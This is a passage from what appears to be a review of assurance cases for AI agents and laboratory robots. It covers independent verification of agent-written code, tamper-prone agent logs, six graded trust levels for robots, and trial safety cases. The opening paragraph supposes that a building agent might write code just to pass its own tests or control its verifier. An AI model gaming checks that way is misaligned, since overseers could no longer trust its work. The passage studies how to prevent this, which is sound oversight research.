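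*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the same principle to software that agents write. Tests by the agent that built the software never count as evidence on their own. The builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. The builder also sees only examples of failures, not the full set of tests, so that it cannot write code just to pass them.

Outsiders who have to rely on an agent's logs face a related problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tools that record what agents do, found no common standard for how trustworthy such records are. As their developers describe them, these tools write to logs that the agent's operator could edit, shorten or reorder. Preventing such changes would solve only part of the problem, because an unaltered log can still contain a wrong inference.

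Dykstra's paper is conceptual, but it suggests a test that a laboratory could run now. Staff change something on purpose and measure how long the system takes to flag the affected claims. For example, they could record a new pipette head and see when the system marks the case's volume evidence as out of date. If that takes two days and the robot prepares five plates a night, it will prepare ten plates before the evidence is flagged.

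### Graded levels for robots

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels for the strength of a claim about a robot. The laboratory examples are added here:

| Level | What the evidence supports | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim about trustworthy use | A video of one good plate |
| T1 | Narrow, predefined behaviour under physical limits and constant supervision | A fixed program with a technician at the bench |
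| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person ready to take over | The agent combines tested pipetting steps |
| T3 | A whole task under validated conditions, including knowing when to stop or ask for help | The robot fills and measures a plate, and asks for help with a blocked tip |
| T4 | Several tasks, with safe handling of foreseeable failures and no immediate human help | Several kinds of plate overnight |
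| T5 | A claim that stays justified as models, tasks and conditions change | Controlled updates, with new tests wherever a change affects the evidence |

A level applies to a particular robot, task, place and set of permissions, so the same robot can be at T3 for handling plates and T0 for handling acid. The level also cannot be higher than the score of the weakest safety-critical part of the case. A robot with a very general model may stay at T1 because nobody has tested its fallback, while a simple industrial machine may reach T4 for a tightly limited job. Hsu and colleagues use a similar rule and also record the separate scores, so a reader can see which part limits the level.

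The levels have no numerical thresholds yet. The survey describes them as a tool for analysis and leaves the thresholds to standards for each field, so two laboratories could currently assign different levels to the same robot.

### Trials of whole assurance cases

Two groups have worked through larger examples. Lee and colleagues applied their templates to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

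In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) invented a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. Team members took different roles to analyse the decision, starting from Google DeepMind's published case. One challenge they examined was that code already in shipped products stays there after the company shuts the agent down. Looking for such gaps led them to change both the system's design and the argument for its safety. They also devised tests of whether the decision-maker understands the case, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

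Barrett and colleagues found that a company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could build into its own. Leading AI developers do not provide one. The laboratory could write all the parts of its case about the robot, the door and the plates, but for the model it would have to rely on published test results and its own trials.
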